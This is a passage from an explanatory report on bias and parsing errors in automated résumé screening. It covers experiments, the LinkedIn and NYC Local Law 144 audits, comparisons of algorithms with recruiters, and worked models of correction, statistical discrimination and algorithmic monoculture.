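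Wilson, Sim and colleagues tested this with 528 people recruited online. Participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three candidates for interview. Two White men and two Black, Asian or Hispanic men were about equally qualified. The fifth candidate had experience for a different job and was included to check that participants were paying attention. Participants who avoided the fifth candidate had to pick two people from one racial group and one from the other. The researchers counted how often White candidates were in the majority.

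| Recommendations, high-status jobs | AI favoured White candidates | Participants favoured White candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 49% |
| Balanced | No preference | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias towards White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias towards the others | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias towards the others | 0% | 9% |

Participants reproduced moderate bias almost exactly and reduced severe bias only a little. The 90% is the share of scenarios in which they chose both White candidates and one of the other two, not the share of chosen candidates who were White. It corresponds to selection rates of 95% for White candidates and 55% for the others, an impact ratio of 0.58.

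Even participants who rated the software's recommendations as poor changed their choices, and previous hiring experience made no clear difference. The researchers also tried an implicit association test, a timed sorting task that some employers use in bias training. Taking it first shifted choices away from racial stereotypes by up to 13 percentage points, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

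The experiment probably overstates how far recruiters would follow a bad recommendation. All four serious candidates were about equally good, so participants lost nothing by accepting the software's suggestion. The software never recommended the unqualified candidate, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would have followed that recommendation. Most participants also had little or no hiring experience, and none faced consequences for a poor choice. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), by contrast, used a real recruitment platform and found that lists drawn up by human recruiters were fairer by gender than lists from the AI alone, and that more deliberation made them fairer still.

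Before the main experiment, 40 people rated the work histories and reported using start and end dates to judge quality. The researchers then deleted the dates so that the candidates would look equally strong. Recruiters who use dates this way would mark down an applicant whose record contains a false gap introduced by the parser, even if the software made no recommendation.

### Why correct fields do not remove this kind of bias

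In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, every record was already correct, with no missing fields or wrong job dates. A correction step that worked perfectly for every applicant would produce records like these, so the gaps the researchers measured would remain.

Suppose the payroll supervisor corrects the hospital job's end date from June 2016 to June 2019, and the computed experience returns to 120 months. A filter that requires 96 months now gives the right result, whatever the applicant's name. But if a language model then scores the full record slightly lower under one name than under another, the supervisor has nothing to correct, because the name and everything else in the record are accurate.

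If a parser drops an applicant's surname or membership of a professional association, the screening model may not detect the applicant's group. Correcting the error could reveal the group, which could help or hurt the applicant depending on the model. No published experiment appears to have tested parsing errors and group signals together, so the size of this effect is unknown.

Employers can instead withhold the name from the model. This removes one signal, but Keita and colleagues' results suggest that others would remain, since changing only the wording raised men's salary estimates. An employer could go further and screen only on verified dates, qualifications and licences. The screening tool would then receive fewer signs of an applicant's group, but its decisions would depend more on whether the parser had recorded those few fields correctly.

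## Audits, field studies and surveys of hiring systems in use

An outside audit found that women made up a smaller share of the top results in LinkedIn's candidate searches than of the full results. Studies inside two large companies found that algorithms picked better candidates than recruiters did, but one type of algorithm more than halved the share of interviews going to Black and Hispanic applicants. In a small survey of computing students, about four in ten complained that parsers misread their résumés. None of these studies measured how often a parsing error led to a rejection.

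### An outside audit of LinkedIn's rankings

Recruiters use LinkedIn Talent Search to find candidates among the site's members. The software retrieves profiles that match the query, then scores each one on how well the person seems to fit and how likely they are to reply. LinkedIn's paper *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (2019) describes a further step that reorders the results to keep the share of women at every point in the list close to their share of all the profiles retrieved. If women make up 40% of the retrieved profiles, the first 25 places should go to 10 women and 15 men.

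Behzad, Devic and colleagues (2026), in *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search*, checked whether this happens in practice. They used a basic $170-a-month recruiter subscription, without LinkedIn's permission, to collect rankings of about 26,000 candidates from 78 queries. They inferred gender from first names, and the results matched 95% of the labels that two of the researchers assigned by hand to 5,700 profiles.

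For specific jobs, where the researchers could collect the full list of results, nearly every query returned too few women on the first page of 25. The gap had almost disappeared by the third or fourth page, but that does little to help women if recruiters start at the top and stop early.

LinkedIn measures such gaps with a statistic called MinSkew, the logarithm of the worst-off group's share of the top results divided by its target share. Zero means every group has its target share. LinkedIn reported that reordering improved the average for the top 100 from −0.259 to −0.011. With natural logarithms, this means the worst-off group went from roughly 77% of its target share to 99%. In the 12 queries with the most complete data, Behzad and colleagues found values significantly worse than −0.011 on each of the first four pages, and women were always the worst-off group.

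Rounding explains some of the gap at the very top, since a list of three people can't be 40% women. After the researchers subtracted the part of the gap that rounding made unavoidable, women's share of the very top places was still too low.

The researchers also repeated queries on five consecutive days. Among the candidates in the top 25 or top 50 on the first day, women were about seven percentage points more likely than men to have dropped out of that group on a later day. A recruiter repeating the search would have been less likely to see the same women again than the same men. The researchers couldn't tell whether a candidate had dropped out because of a new job or because the software had reordered the list.

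The audit gives direct evidence about a product that recruiters use, but only from searches made in New York with a limited subscription. It compares women's share of the top places with their share of the results, so it can't show who was better qualified or whom the software failed to retrieve. A missing skill or job title could keep someone out of the results. Parsing probably didn't cause the gap in the rankings, because LinkedIn members largely write their own profiles.

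### What New York City's bias audits measure

New York City has enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023. The law requires an employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates (DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026). The audit reports impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, but doesn't cover age or disability. The law sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although someone suing for discrimination could use that figure as evidence.

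Auditors compare the share of each group that a tool selects or, if the tool scores applicants, the share that scores above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) argue in *Local Law 144* that comparing shares above the median can miss bias in the rest of the distribution. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median, but the 20 highest scores all belong to men. The shares are equal, so the impact ratio is 1.0, yet an employer that interviews the top 20 will interview no women. Filippi and colleagues work for Holistic AI, a company that conducts many of these audits.

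Few employers publish audits of their hiring systems. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in late 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The final count was 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues searched for more than a year and found reports from 31 organisations, some of them software vendors. They found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue.

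A missing report doesn't prove that an employer broke the law, because the law covers a tool only if its output is the sole factor in a decision, counts for more than any other factor, or overrules other conclusions, including a person's. An employer whose recruiters treat a grade from A to D as one factor among several may decide that the law doesn't cover its software. Of the 26 employers that answered the *Null Compliance* researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Another said it used such tools, but not for jobs in New York City.

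In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called enforcement of New York City's Local Law 144 "ineffective". According to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), the Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, where the city's own agency had found one. The review covered July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DCI conducts bias audits, so it has a commercial interest in the law. The city has since ordered a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees, under New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026).

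### What the published audits found

Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the reports collected for *Null Compliance* were below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues later analysed 116 audits and found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of them. This figure is higher partly because each audit contains many ratios and a single low one is enough for the audit to be counted. All the low ratios in the later study came from comparing groups by race or ethnicity, alone or combined with sex.

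Both collections probably make the tools look better than they are. In a companion study to *Null Compliance*, several auditors told researchers that clients had paid for audits of tools covered by the law and then declined to publish them. An employer with a bad result has good reason to keep it private, since the penalty for not publishing may cost less than a discrimination case.

Readers may also learn little about an employer from the audit it posts. Employers can pool their data with other employers using the same software, and Gerchick and colleagues often couldn't tell how much came from the employer's own applicants. Some audits used artificial test data instead. In one, the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function, which would make the results meaningless as evidence about the tool.

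Missing information about applicants creates a further problem. In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants and left them out of the ratios. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much difference those people could make. If a tool selected *s* of the *a* applicants known to belong to a group, and *x* more applicants might belong to it, the group's true selection rate lies between these limits:

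s / (a + x) and (s + x) / (a + x)

Suppose 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women passed, which gives an impact ratio of 0.80, and another 50 applicants did not state their sex. If those 50 were all women and all failed, the women's pass rate would be 27% (40 of 150) and the ratio would fall to 0.53. If they all passed instead, the women's rate would be 60%, higher than the men's.

Under this extreme assumption, 70% of the ratios in the published audits could really be below 0.8. The figure was 28% when the researchers assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the rest. Both figures allow for the worst case in how many of the missing applicants passed, so they show how uncertain the audits are and don't estimate how many tools fall below the four-fifths line.

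### Why selection rates cannot reveal a parsing error

Even an audit with complete data would not show whether a parser had caused a low ratio between two groups' pass rates. For example, three employers could each pass 40 of 100 applicants from group A and 30 of 100 from group B, for different reasons.

| Employer | Why fewer people from group B passed | Impact ratio | Would correcting the records help? |
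|---|---|---|---|
| First | The parser lost the job dates of 10 qualified applicants | 0.75 | Yes |
| Second | The records were correct, but a model marked down 10 qualified applicants because of their names | 0.75 | No |
| Third | The records were correct, and 10 fewer applicants met the requirements | 0.75 | No |

The three audits would be identical, and a parser that harmed both groups equally would not lower the ratio at all.

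An auditor would need both correct and parsed records to tell these cases apart, but Local Law 144 requires only the outcomes. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the law also does not specify whether the auditor should examine the tool alone or the whole process around it. An auditor who examines only a ranking model will accept the parsed records without checking them.

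An audit could omit the worst parsing failures. Workday's HiredScore assigns no grade when it can't parse a résumé, and the audit calculation for scoring tools depends on applicants' scores. Unless the auditor counts ungraded applicants separately, the ratio would cover only people whose résumés the software could read, so a group whose résumés often fail to parse could appear to do well.

### Algorithms compared with recruiters

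An audit of a tool can't show whether applicants would have done better without it. *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill, 2020) reports a field experiment that tested that question at a large company hiring software engineers. The company had trained an algorithm on past applications to predict who would pass its interviews. During the experiment, the algorithm overrode the decisions of experienced human screeners at random. The interviewers did not know which candidates the algorithm had chosen.

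Candidates the algorithm chose but the screeners would have rejected were 14% more likely to pass the interview and get an offer than those both would have chosen. They were also 18% more likely to accept an offer, and more productive once hired. The gains came mainly from candidates with unusual backgrounds. The algorithm increased hiring of women, racial minorities, graduates of less selective colleges, and people without referrals or previous work experience.

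Because Cowgill assigned the overrides at random, the experiment gives strong evidence about the effect of this algorithm at this company. It also shows why looking inside an algorithm can mislead, since a model that gives inexperienced applicants a lower score may still help them if the recruiters it replaces penalise inexperience even more.

Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025) found in *Hiring as Exploration* that the design of a hiring algorithm can determine which groups benefit. They used 88,666 applications for analyst, consulting and similar jobs at a Fortune 500 company between 2016 and 2019. They compared algorithms with the company's full-time recruiters, who chose interviewees using only applicants' online submissions and rejected 95% of applicants.

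The researchers compared these decisions with what two algorithms would have chosen. A conventional model picks the applicants most likely to be hired, judging by past results. An exploring algorithm also favours applicants whose estimated chances are less certain. Suppose two applicants each have an estimated 10% chance of being hired. One has a common background and a plausible range of 8% to 12%. The other has a background that few past interviewees shared, and a range of 3% to 17%. The exploring algorithm picks the applicant with the wider range because the true chance might be as high as 17%, then uses the interview result to improve its later estimates.

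| Who chooses | Black and Hispanic share of interviewees | Their interview rate relative to everyone else's | Interviewees hired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 0.69 | 10% |
| Conventional algorithm | 4.2% | 0.29 | 32% (estimate) |
| Exploring algorithm | 24.3% | 2.15 | 27% (estimate) |

The third column is calculated from the second column and the 13% share of applicants who were Black or Hispanic. By this rough measure, all three methods would fail the four-fifths rule, though with the exploring algorithm, applicants who were not Black or Hispanic would have the lower selection rate. Both algorithms also chose a larger share of women than the recruiters did. Even without access to race, ethnicity and gender, the algorithms selected more Black, Hispanic and female applicants than the recruiters had.

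This was a simulation on past data, and the company did not use either algorithm to choose interviewees. The researchers could see the race and gender of everyone an algorithm would have picked, so the figures in the second column are fairly reliable. The hiring rates are less certain, because Li and colleagues had to use the results of interviewed applicants to estimate how similar applicants who were never interviewed would have done. Two other methods, including one that used the random assignment of applicants to stricter or more lenient recruiters, also favoured the algorithms. All three methods measure quality by the company's hiring decisions, so any bias among the interviewers would carry over into the results.

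Cowgill's algorithm and the conventional one in *Hiring as Exploration* both learned from past hiring, but Cowgill's helped racial minorities while the other cut their share of interviews. Cowgill's theory suggests that the result depends on how consistent recruiters are. Inconsistent recruiters sometimes interview people they would normally reject, and an algorithm can learn from how those people perform. If recruiters always reject such people, the algorithm has no successes to learn from and repeats the bias. No one has tested whether this explains the different results at the two companies, which also hired for different jobs.

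Newer field experiments have looked at other stages of hiring. Avery and colleagues (2024) found that women were more likely to finish an application, relative to men, when they expected AI to assess them. Without AI scores, human evaluators rated women lower than men, and showing evaluators the scores closed that gap. In *A Brave New World of Hiring*, a 2026 field experiment, an AI assessment of recorded interviews predicted applicants' later success in the job market substantially better than human recruiters did. Recorded interviews contain information that résumés don't, so this result doesn't show how well software would judge résumés.

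All these studies compare ways of judging applicants, but none varies how accurately software recorded the applicants' details. Human reviewers do not reliably correct the software's bad decisions. Cowgill's screeners deferred to the algorithm when they learned its decision, and participants in the laboratory experiment by Wilson, Sim and colleagues mostly followed biased recommendations.

### How recruiters work through a list

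The damage from a parsing error also depends on how recruiters search the records. *The Initial Screening Order Problem* (Alvarez, Mastropietro and Ruggieri, 2023) describes how recruiters at a large European company searched for candidates in Taleo, Oracle's applicant tracking system. The recruiters chose which field to sort candidates by, such as surname. Some then went through the entire list, while others stopped once they had found enough people who met the basic requirements. They aimed to spend about a minute on each candidate.

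When recruiters work this way, even an error in a name can keep an applicant from getting an interview. If a parser files "García" as a middle name, Ana García López moves from G to L in an alphabetical list. A recruiter who has enough candidates by K will not open her application. The company did not measure how often parsing errors had this effect, and its practices may not be typical, but the example shows that a field can affect who gets an interview even when no filter or score uses it.

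### What employers say about their filters

The best-known survey of employers is *Hidden Workers* (2021), by Joseph Fuller and colleagues at Harvard Business School and the consulting firm Accenture. They surveyed more than 2,250 executives in the US, the UK and Germany. Li and colleagues note that 94% of respondents used an automated tool to filter or rank candidates.

Fuller and colleagues also asked employers whether these systems screened out qualified people for not matching the exact criteria in the job description. For high-skilled jobs, 88% of employers agreed that this happened, and for middle-skilled jobs, 94% did. These figures are shares of employers and don't measure how many qualified applicants each employer's system rejected. The 88% figure is sometimes misquoted as the share of qualified applicants whom software rejects.

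The survey attributes the problem to the criteria employers set, and doesn't cover whether the software applied them to accurate records. But some of those criteria depend on fields that parsers get wrong. Nearly half of the companies filtered out applicants with a work history gap of more than six months. The payroll supervisor with the false three-year gap would fail that filter at any of these companies that calculated gaps from parsed dates.

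### What applicants say about parsers

In *Procedural Justice and Fairness in Automated Resume Parsers for Tech Hiring*, Vaishampayan, Farzanehpour and Brown (2023) asked 103 computing students about their views and experiences of résumé parsers. When asked an open question about what they liked or disliked, 43 students complained that parsers misread their résumés. One reported trouble with a two-column format, and another said that parsers put information in irrelevant places whatever the résumé's format.

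The paper calls these 43 students a majority, but they are 42% of the 103 respondents. If all 43 were among the 74 respondents who had used a parser, they would be 58% of that group. Neither percentage measures how often parsers make errors, because the researchers did not examine any parsed records. A student who has applied for 50 jobs may remember one bad form, and another may have stopped noticing the mistakes.

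Most of the students (77%) preferred to have a person rather than software screen their applications. Yet 55 of the 80 who gave a valid answer about bias said that parsers reduce it, often because software could hide names and other personal details from recruiters. A student could hold both views, partly because the survey used "parser" for systems that rank applicants as well as those that fill in forms. Someone could dislike the form-filling and still hope that the ranking would be impartial. When the students ranked possible features, 39 put anonymous résumés first, 22 the ability to handle different templates, and 13 more accurate parsing.

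The paper also reports that students from under-represented groups found parsers significantly less transparent than others did. The statistics behind this finding contain errors. For gender, the paper gives a *t* value of 31,662 and a *p*-value of 0.001, which can't both be right, and the value for race differs between the text and the table. Differences in trust by race and gender were not significant.

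For *Navigating Automated Hiring*, Armstrong and Metaxa (2025) surveyed 448 computing students at three universities in Philadelphia. The students rated the fairness of 15 imaginary hiring processes, which combined three kinds of assessment with five levels of automation. They gave the lowest ratings to processes run by AI alone, and objected less to AI marking a coding test than to AI judging a résumé or an interview.

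If AI was to make the first decision, the students preferred that a person check its rejections rather than its acceptances, rating this 0.48 points fairer on a five-point scale. Checking rejections is also the better safeguard against a parsing error, such as a wrong date, that makes an applicant look unqualified, as long as the reviewer opens the original résumé. A recruiter who sees only the parsed record would see the same error and confirm the rejection.

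To improve their chances, about 42% of the students surveyed had added keywords from the job description to their résumés, and 26% had run their résumés through a scanner to see how software might read them. Neither group was significantly more likely to have a job offer. Students were more likely to have an offer if they had referrals for a larger share of their applications or came from richer families.

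This doesn't prove that checking a résumé is useless. Students chose their own strategies, so those who were struggling may have been more likely to use a scanner. The analysis of job offers also covered far fewer people than the full survey, because only 300 were applying for jobs and many did not give their family income. In addition, a scanner shows how one piece of software reads a résumé but doesn't change the employer's record.

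Applicants have little basis for judging whether a parsing error led to their rejection. In the same survey, 77% of students did not know how employers had used their data, and 83% had received no feedback from automated systems. Someone who spots a wrong date on an application form can report it, but cannot link it to a rejection without knowing why they were rejected.

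## How correction changes error rates and group gaps: a worked model

A correction step can reduce wrongful rejections in every group and still widen the gap between groups. A short formula shows how the result depends on who makes the corrections and how one measures the gap. No published study has measured the formula's terms by group for résumé parsing, so the numbers in the worked examples below are all illustrative.

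### The formula

A parsing error is decisive if it changes the employer's decision. The payroll supervisor's misread end date, which cut 120 months of experience to 84, is decisive for a job that requires 96 months and harmless for one that requires 60. The share of records that still have a decisive error after the correction step is

r = e(1 − s·f) + (1 − e)·n

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| r | Residual error: the share of records with a decisive field wrong after correction |
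| e | The share of records with a decisive field wrong before correction |
| s | The chance that the applicant notices the error |
| f | The chance that an applicant who notices the error fixes it |
| n | The chance that an applicant makes a correct decisive field wrong |

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 records have a decisive error (e = 10%). If 60% of the affected applicants notice the error and half of those fix it, 30 records become correct and 70 stay wrong. If applicants also introduce decisive errors into 1% of the 900 correct records, 9 more records become wrong, and the error rate after correction (r) is 7.9%.

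Only the product of s and f affects the result, but a low s and a low f need different remedies. Showing the résumé beside the form could raise s, but it wouldn't help an applicant who sees the wrong degree and can't find the right one in the drop-down menu, which is a problem with f.

### Two employers, opposite results

In this model, a retailer and a bank each receive 1,000 applications from group A and 1,000 from group B. In each group, 30% of applicants are qualified, and errors are equally common among qualified and unqualified people. The filter passes every qualified applicant whose record is correct and rejects everyone else. Nobody changes a correct field to an incorrect one, so n = 0.

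| | Retailer, before | Retailer, after | Bank, before | Bank, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate, group A | 10% | 2% | 10% | 1% |
| Error rate, group B | 20% | 10% | 12% | 9.6% |
| Qualified people wrongly rejected, A | 30 | 6 | 30 | 3 |
| Qualified people wrongly rejected, B | 60 | 30 | 36 | 29 |
| Selection rate, A | 27% | 29.4% | 27% | 29.7% |
| Selection rate, B | 24% | 27% | 26.4% | 27.1% |
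| Impact ratio | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| B's error rate divided by A's | 2 | 5 | 1.2 | 9.6 |

At the retailer, applicants fix 80% of the errors in group A and 50% of those in group B. Because group B started with twice as many errors, correction still saves more of its qualified applicants from wrongful rejection, 30 compared with 24 in group A, so the impact ratio rises. But the ratio of B's error rate to A's grows from two to five, and B's share of all wrongful rejections grows from two-thirds to five-sixths.

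At the bank, the two groups start almost level. Applicants fix 90% of the errors in group A but only 20% of those in group B, so correction keeps 27 qualified people in A and about 7 in B from losing out. Fewer people in each group lose out, but both measures of the gap between the groups get worse.

The ratio of error rates rises whenever group A fixes a larger share of its errors than group B does, however many errors each group had. The impact ratio rises only if correction increases B's number of correct records by a larger percentage than A's. At the retailer, B gains 10 correct records for every 80 it already had (12.5%) and A gains 8 for every 90 (8.9%), so the impact ratio rises. At the bank, B gains 2.7% and A gains 10%, so it falls.

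All four impact ratios are above 0.80, so an auditor who applied the four-fifths rule would see no warning sign at either employer.

### When the employer has a fixed number of places

Both groups gain in these examples because the filter can pass any number of people. Suppose instead that the bank interviews 200 people, chosen at random from those who pass. Before correction, 264 of the 534 who pass are from group B, and they get about 99 interviews. After correction, 271 of 568 are from group B, and they get about 95. Group B has fewer errors but gets fewer interviews, because it now competes with more people from group A. At the retailer, group B's interviews rise slightly, from about 94 to 96.

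### Relaxing the other assumptions

False edits matter more as parsers improve. At the bank, applicants in group B fix 2.4 records in every 100, but they could also introduce errors into the 88 that were already correct. If they do so in more than 2.7% of those 88, the correction step leaves group B with more errors than it had before. If a parser gets only 2% of records wrong and applicants fix half of those, the break-even point is about 1%.

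Some errors favour the applicant, who has little reason to fix them. Suppose the retailer's parser credits 30 unqualified people in group B with experience they don't have, and makes no such mistake in group A. Before correction, 270 people pass from each group, so the impact ratio is 1.0, even though the retailer has rejected 60 qualified people from group B and 30 from group A. If applicants then correct only the errors that hurt them, 300 people pass from group B and 294 from group A. Group B now appears to have the advantage, but it has five times as many wrongful rejections as group A.

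Having many fields to check may also make applicants abandon the form. At the retailer, correction lets 270 people from group B pass instead of 240. If more than 11% of the group's qualified applicants leave because of the extra work, fewer than 240 will pass. At the bank, where correction helps group B very little, losing 2.7% is enough to cancel the gain. These figures assume that applicants who leave have the same error rate as those who stay. An audit based on submitted applications would not count the applicants who leave.

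For a field that applicants never see, s is zero. If half of the bank's decisive errors are in such fields, residual error is 5.5% in group A and 10.8% in group B. The impact ratio of 0.94 looks better than the 0.91 in the table, but only because group A has lost much of the benefit of correction. Applicants in group A can't get their error rate below 5%, however careful they are.

The formula also assumes that each record has at most one decisive error. If a misread column produces two, and an applicant has an independent 80% chance of fixing each, the chance of fixing both is 64%. A group with more of these records would have a lower overall correction rate even if its members were just as careful.

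### Why correction may cost one group more

Correcting a record takes time, a suitable device and enough fluency in the form's language to spot a mistake. Two papers model what happens when changing one's data is harder for one group than for another.

In *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018) assume that a decision-maker publishes a single cutoff and that people then put effort into improving how they appear. The decision-maker knows how hard this is for each group but can't set separate cutoffs. Suppose an employer wants people with a true score of at least 60. Applicants in group A can add up to 20 points to the score they present before the effort outweighs the value of the job to them, and those in group B can add up to 10.

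| Published cutoff | Lowest true score that passes, A | Lowest true score that passes, B |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 50 | 60 |
| 75 | 55 | 65 |
| 80 | 60 | 70 |

A cutoff of 70 is right for group B but admits unqualified people from group A, while a cutoff of 80 is right for A but rejects qualified people from B. Any cutoff in between makes some of both errors, and one outside this range only adds mistakes. Hu and colleagues prove the general result that wrongful admissions occur only in the group with lower costs and wrongful rejections only in the group with higher costs.

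Their applicants start with accurate data and inflate it, whereas an honest correction fixes data that was wrong. If everyone corrects honestly, the unqualified people in group A lose their advantage. The group that finds correction harder would still leave more of its errors in place, as group B does at the bank.

Hu and colleagues also found that reducing the disadvantaged group's costs can backfire. In the example, suppose that a subsidy lets group B add up to 15 points, and that the employer raises the cutoff from 70 to 75 because it doesn't want to miss anyone qualified from B. Someone in B with a true score of 65 used to add 5 of a possible 10 points, which cost them half the job's value. Now they must add 10 of a possible 15, which costs two-thirds of it. People in group A must also add more, and those with true scores of 50 to 54 no longer pass. The employer makes fewer mistakes,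 but no applicant is better off. This effect depends on the employer raising its standard in response, so an easier correction form would not have it if the employer still required eight years of experience.

*The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) defines "social burden" as the average effort a qualified person needs to be accepted, and the "social gap" as the difference in burden between two groups. If the groups have identical features but every change takes group B κ times as much effort, the gap is (κ − 1) times A's burden, so it never shrinks as the decision-maker raises the threshold for acceptance. On a correction form, if checking takes people in A 5 minutes and people in B 15, the gap is 10 minutes, and doubling the number of fields to check makes it 20. The result assumes that B's effort is always the same multiple of A's, but real differences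 may be less regular. For example, someone who reads the language slowly may need three times as long to check a job description but no extra time for a phone number.

Milli and colleagues point out that a high burden can stop an equally qualified person from applying. *Addressing Strategic Manipulation Disparities in Fair Classification* (2022) shows that groups with equal selection rates can still face unequal burdens. For example, two groups could each pass at a rate of 30% while members of one spend three times as long on the form.

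### What employers infer from unreliable records

So far the employer has treated each record as accurate. An employer that knows some records are unreliable may give them less weight, which can disadvantage a group even when errors in its members' records are as likely to help them as to hurt.

The economist Edmund Phelps proposed a model of this in 1972, and Aigner and Cain (1977), in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, examined what it implies. An employer wants to know an applicant's true skill, q, but sees only an indicator, y, which equals q plus a random error, u. The errors average zero and don't depend on skill, and both follow a normal distribution. The employer's best prediction is

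predicted skill = (1 − γ) × group average + γ × y, where γ = Var(q) / (Var(q) + Var(u))

The term γ is the indicator's reliability. If γ is 1, the employer relies entirely on the individual's score, and if it is 0, the score carries no information, so the employer assigns everyone their group's average.

Suppose true skill averages 100 in both groups, with a standard deviation of 20. Before correction, the errors in both groups' records also have a standard deviation of 20, so γ is 0.5. Group A then corrects its records, which halves the standard deviation of its errors to 10 and raises its γ to 0.8, while group B's records don't change.

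| | Group A, after correction | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted skill for a recorded score of 130 | 124 | 115 |
| Predicted skill for a recorded score of 70 | 76 | 85 |
| Share with predicted skill of 120 or more | 13% | 8% |

The employer now rates strong applicants from B lower than applicants from A with the same recorded score, and weak ones higher. These differences cancel out on average, which is why Aigner and Cain argue that Phelps's model does not by itself produce unequal average pay for equally able groups. Unequal average pay also requires employers to either dislike risk or hire only above a cutoff, and screening uses a cutoff. If the employer interviews people with a predicted skill of 120 or more, the impact ratio falls from 1.0 before correction to 0.60 after it, although 16% of each group truly meets the standard.

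This result requires an employer that knows each applicant's group and predicts separately for each one. A filter that applied one cutoff of 125 to everyone's recorded score would pass 13% of group A and 19% of group B, because random errors push more of B's applicants above it. But parsing errors may not be random in this way. Most of the errors made by the commercial parser Bello were omissions, which tend to lower computed experience. Errors that mainly lower scores can hurt a group even if the employer doesn't know who belongs to it.

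Aigner and Cain note that a constant error is harmless if the employer knows about it and adjusts. If a parser always dropped 12 months from one group's records, the employer could add them back. It can't do that when the parser drops five years from some records and nothing from others.

They doubted that this kind of inference explains much real discrimination, partly because a large gap should encourage someone to develop a better test. Chambers and Echenique (2018) give a modern version of the argument, in which workers from a group with a more informative signal may be worth more to a firm before it sees any individual's signal. In résumé screening, the pressure for better tests may be weak, because an employer that never meets the people its filter rejects has little chance to learn that their records were wrong.

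### One parser, ten employers

A qualified person who loses one job to a parsing error can apply for another, but that helps less if the next employer uses the same parser. Employers with different applicant tracking systems may still use the same parser, such as Textkernel's.

Suppose every qualified applicant sends the same file to ten employers, each with a 10% rate of decisive errors and no correction step. The errors are independent if the employers use ten unrelated parsers, but if they all share one parser, a file that causes an error at one employer causes the same error at all ten.

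| | Independent errors | One shared parser |
|---|---|---|
| Average wrongful rejections per applicant | 1 | 1 |
| Applicants with at least one | 65% | 10% |
| Applicants wrongly rejected by all ten | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 10 |

The total harm is the same, but the shared parser concentrates it on fewer people. This assumes all ten employers use the same version and settings, and that the error decides the outcome at each one.

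Correction forms can reduce the share of applicants rejected by all ten employers. If each applicant has a 50% chance of fixing the error on each form, independently of the other forms, that share falls from 10% to about 0.01%. But if half of the applicants always fix the error and the other half never notice it, the share falls only to 5%. If the bank's correction rates reflected the same kind of fixed difference between applicants, all ten employers would still reject 1% of group A and 9.6% of group B.

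Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, measure such repetition by dividing the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the systems failed independently. A result of 1 means no extra repetition. In their experiments, systems that shared training data reliably failed the same people more often. Results for systems built on the same general-purpose model were mixed and depended on how developers had adapted it. So two vendors' parsers built on the same language model may make the same mistakes, but we can't assume they do.

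The best evidence from real hiring comes from screening based on online games rather than résumés. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) studied about 4 million applications screened by the vendor pymetrics for 156 employers. Applicants played the games, and pymetrics stored their results and reused them for later applications within 330 days. Of the 522 people who applied to exactly ten positions, about 20 (4%) were recommended for none, more than independent decisions would produce. That group is small, but the excess appeared at every number of applications.

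The researchers also calculated how a sample of 939 applicants would have fared with 495 of the vendor's models. Every applicant would have been recommended by at least 52 of them. Under more realistic application patterns, people needed 25 applications to bring their risk of being rejected everywhere to below 0.1%, compared with 10 if decisions were independent.

For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed an experiment that sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies, and found no more repeated rejection than chance would produce. The comparison is imperfect because the experiment's designers made the fictitious applicants about equally appealing, while real applicants differ in ability and weak ones may deserve rejection everywhere. The researchers had no independent measure of ability, so they couldn't separate deserved rejections from repeated mistakes.

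Sharing an algorithm can also hurt employers. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) model two firms that take turns, in random order, hiring one person each from the same pool. Each firm can use its own recruiter's ranking or a more accurate algorithm available to both. If both use the algorithm, the second firm hires the runner-up from the same ranking, so the same mistakes affect both hires. Its own recruiter would instead give it an independent ranking of the remaining candidates. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that there is always some algorithm that is more accurate than the recruiters and that both firms would choose, even though the two would make better hires overall by using their own recruiters.

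The proof needs two conditions. When two equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, each ranking's first choice must be better on average than its own second choice. The second firm must also do better when its rival uses a less accurate ranking. The theorem does not cover every shared algorithm, and a nearly perfect one would still beat the recruiters. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) finds that firms sharing an algorithm can do much better if they consider whom the others will interview, instead of all interviewing the top scorers. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) concludes that, in its model of a hiring market, sharing poses no grave risk to overall welfare. Even if average welfare is acceptable, a few people could still be rejected by every firm.

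Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, dispute that more people go without work when employers share an algorithm. If the number of jobs is fixed, so is the number of people who don't get one. With three candidates and two jobs, one person misses out whether or not the firms share a ranking, and if the rankings are random, each candidate's risk is one in three either way. On this view, the table of ten employers exaggerates the danger, because it shows more people passing when parsers are independent but doesn't account for the number of jobs available.

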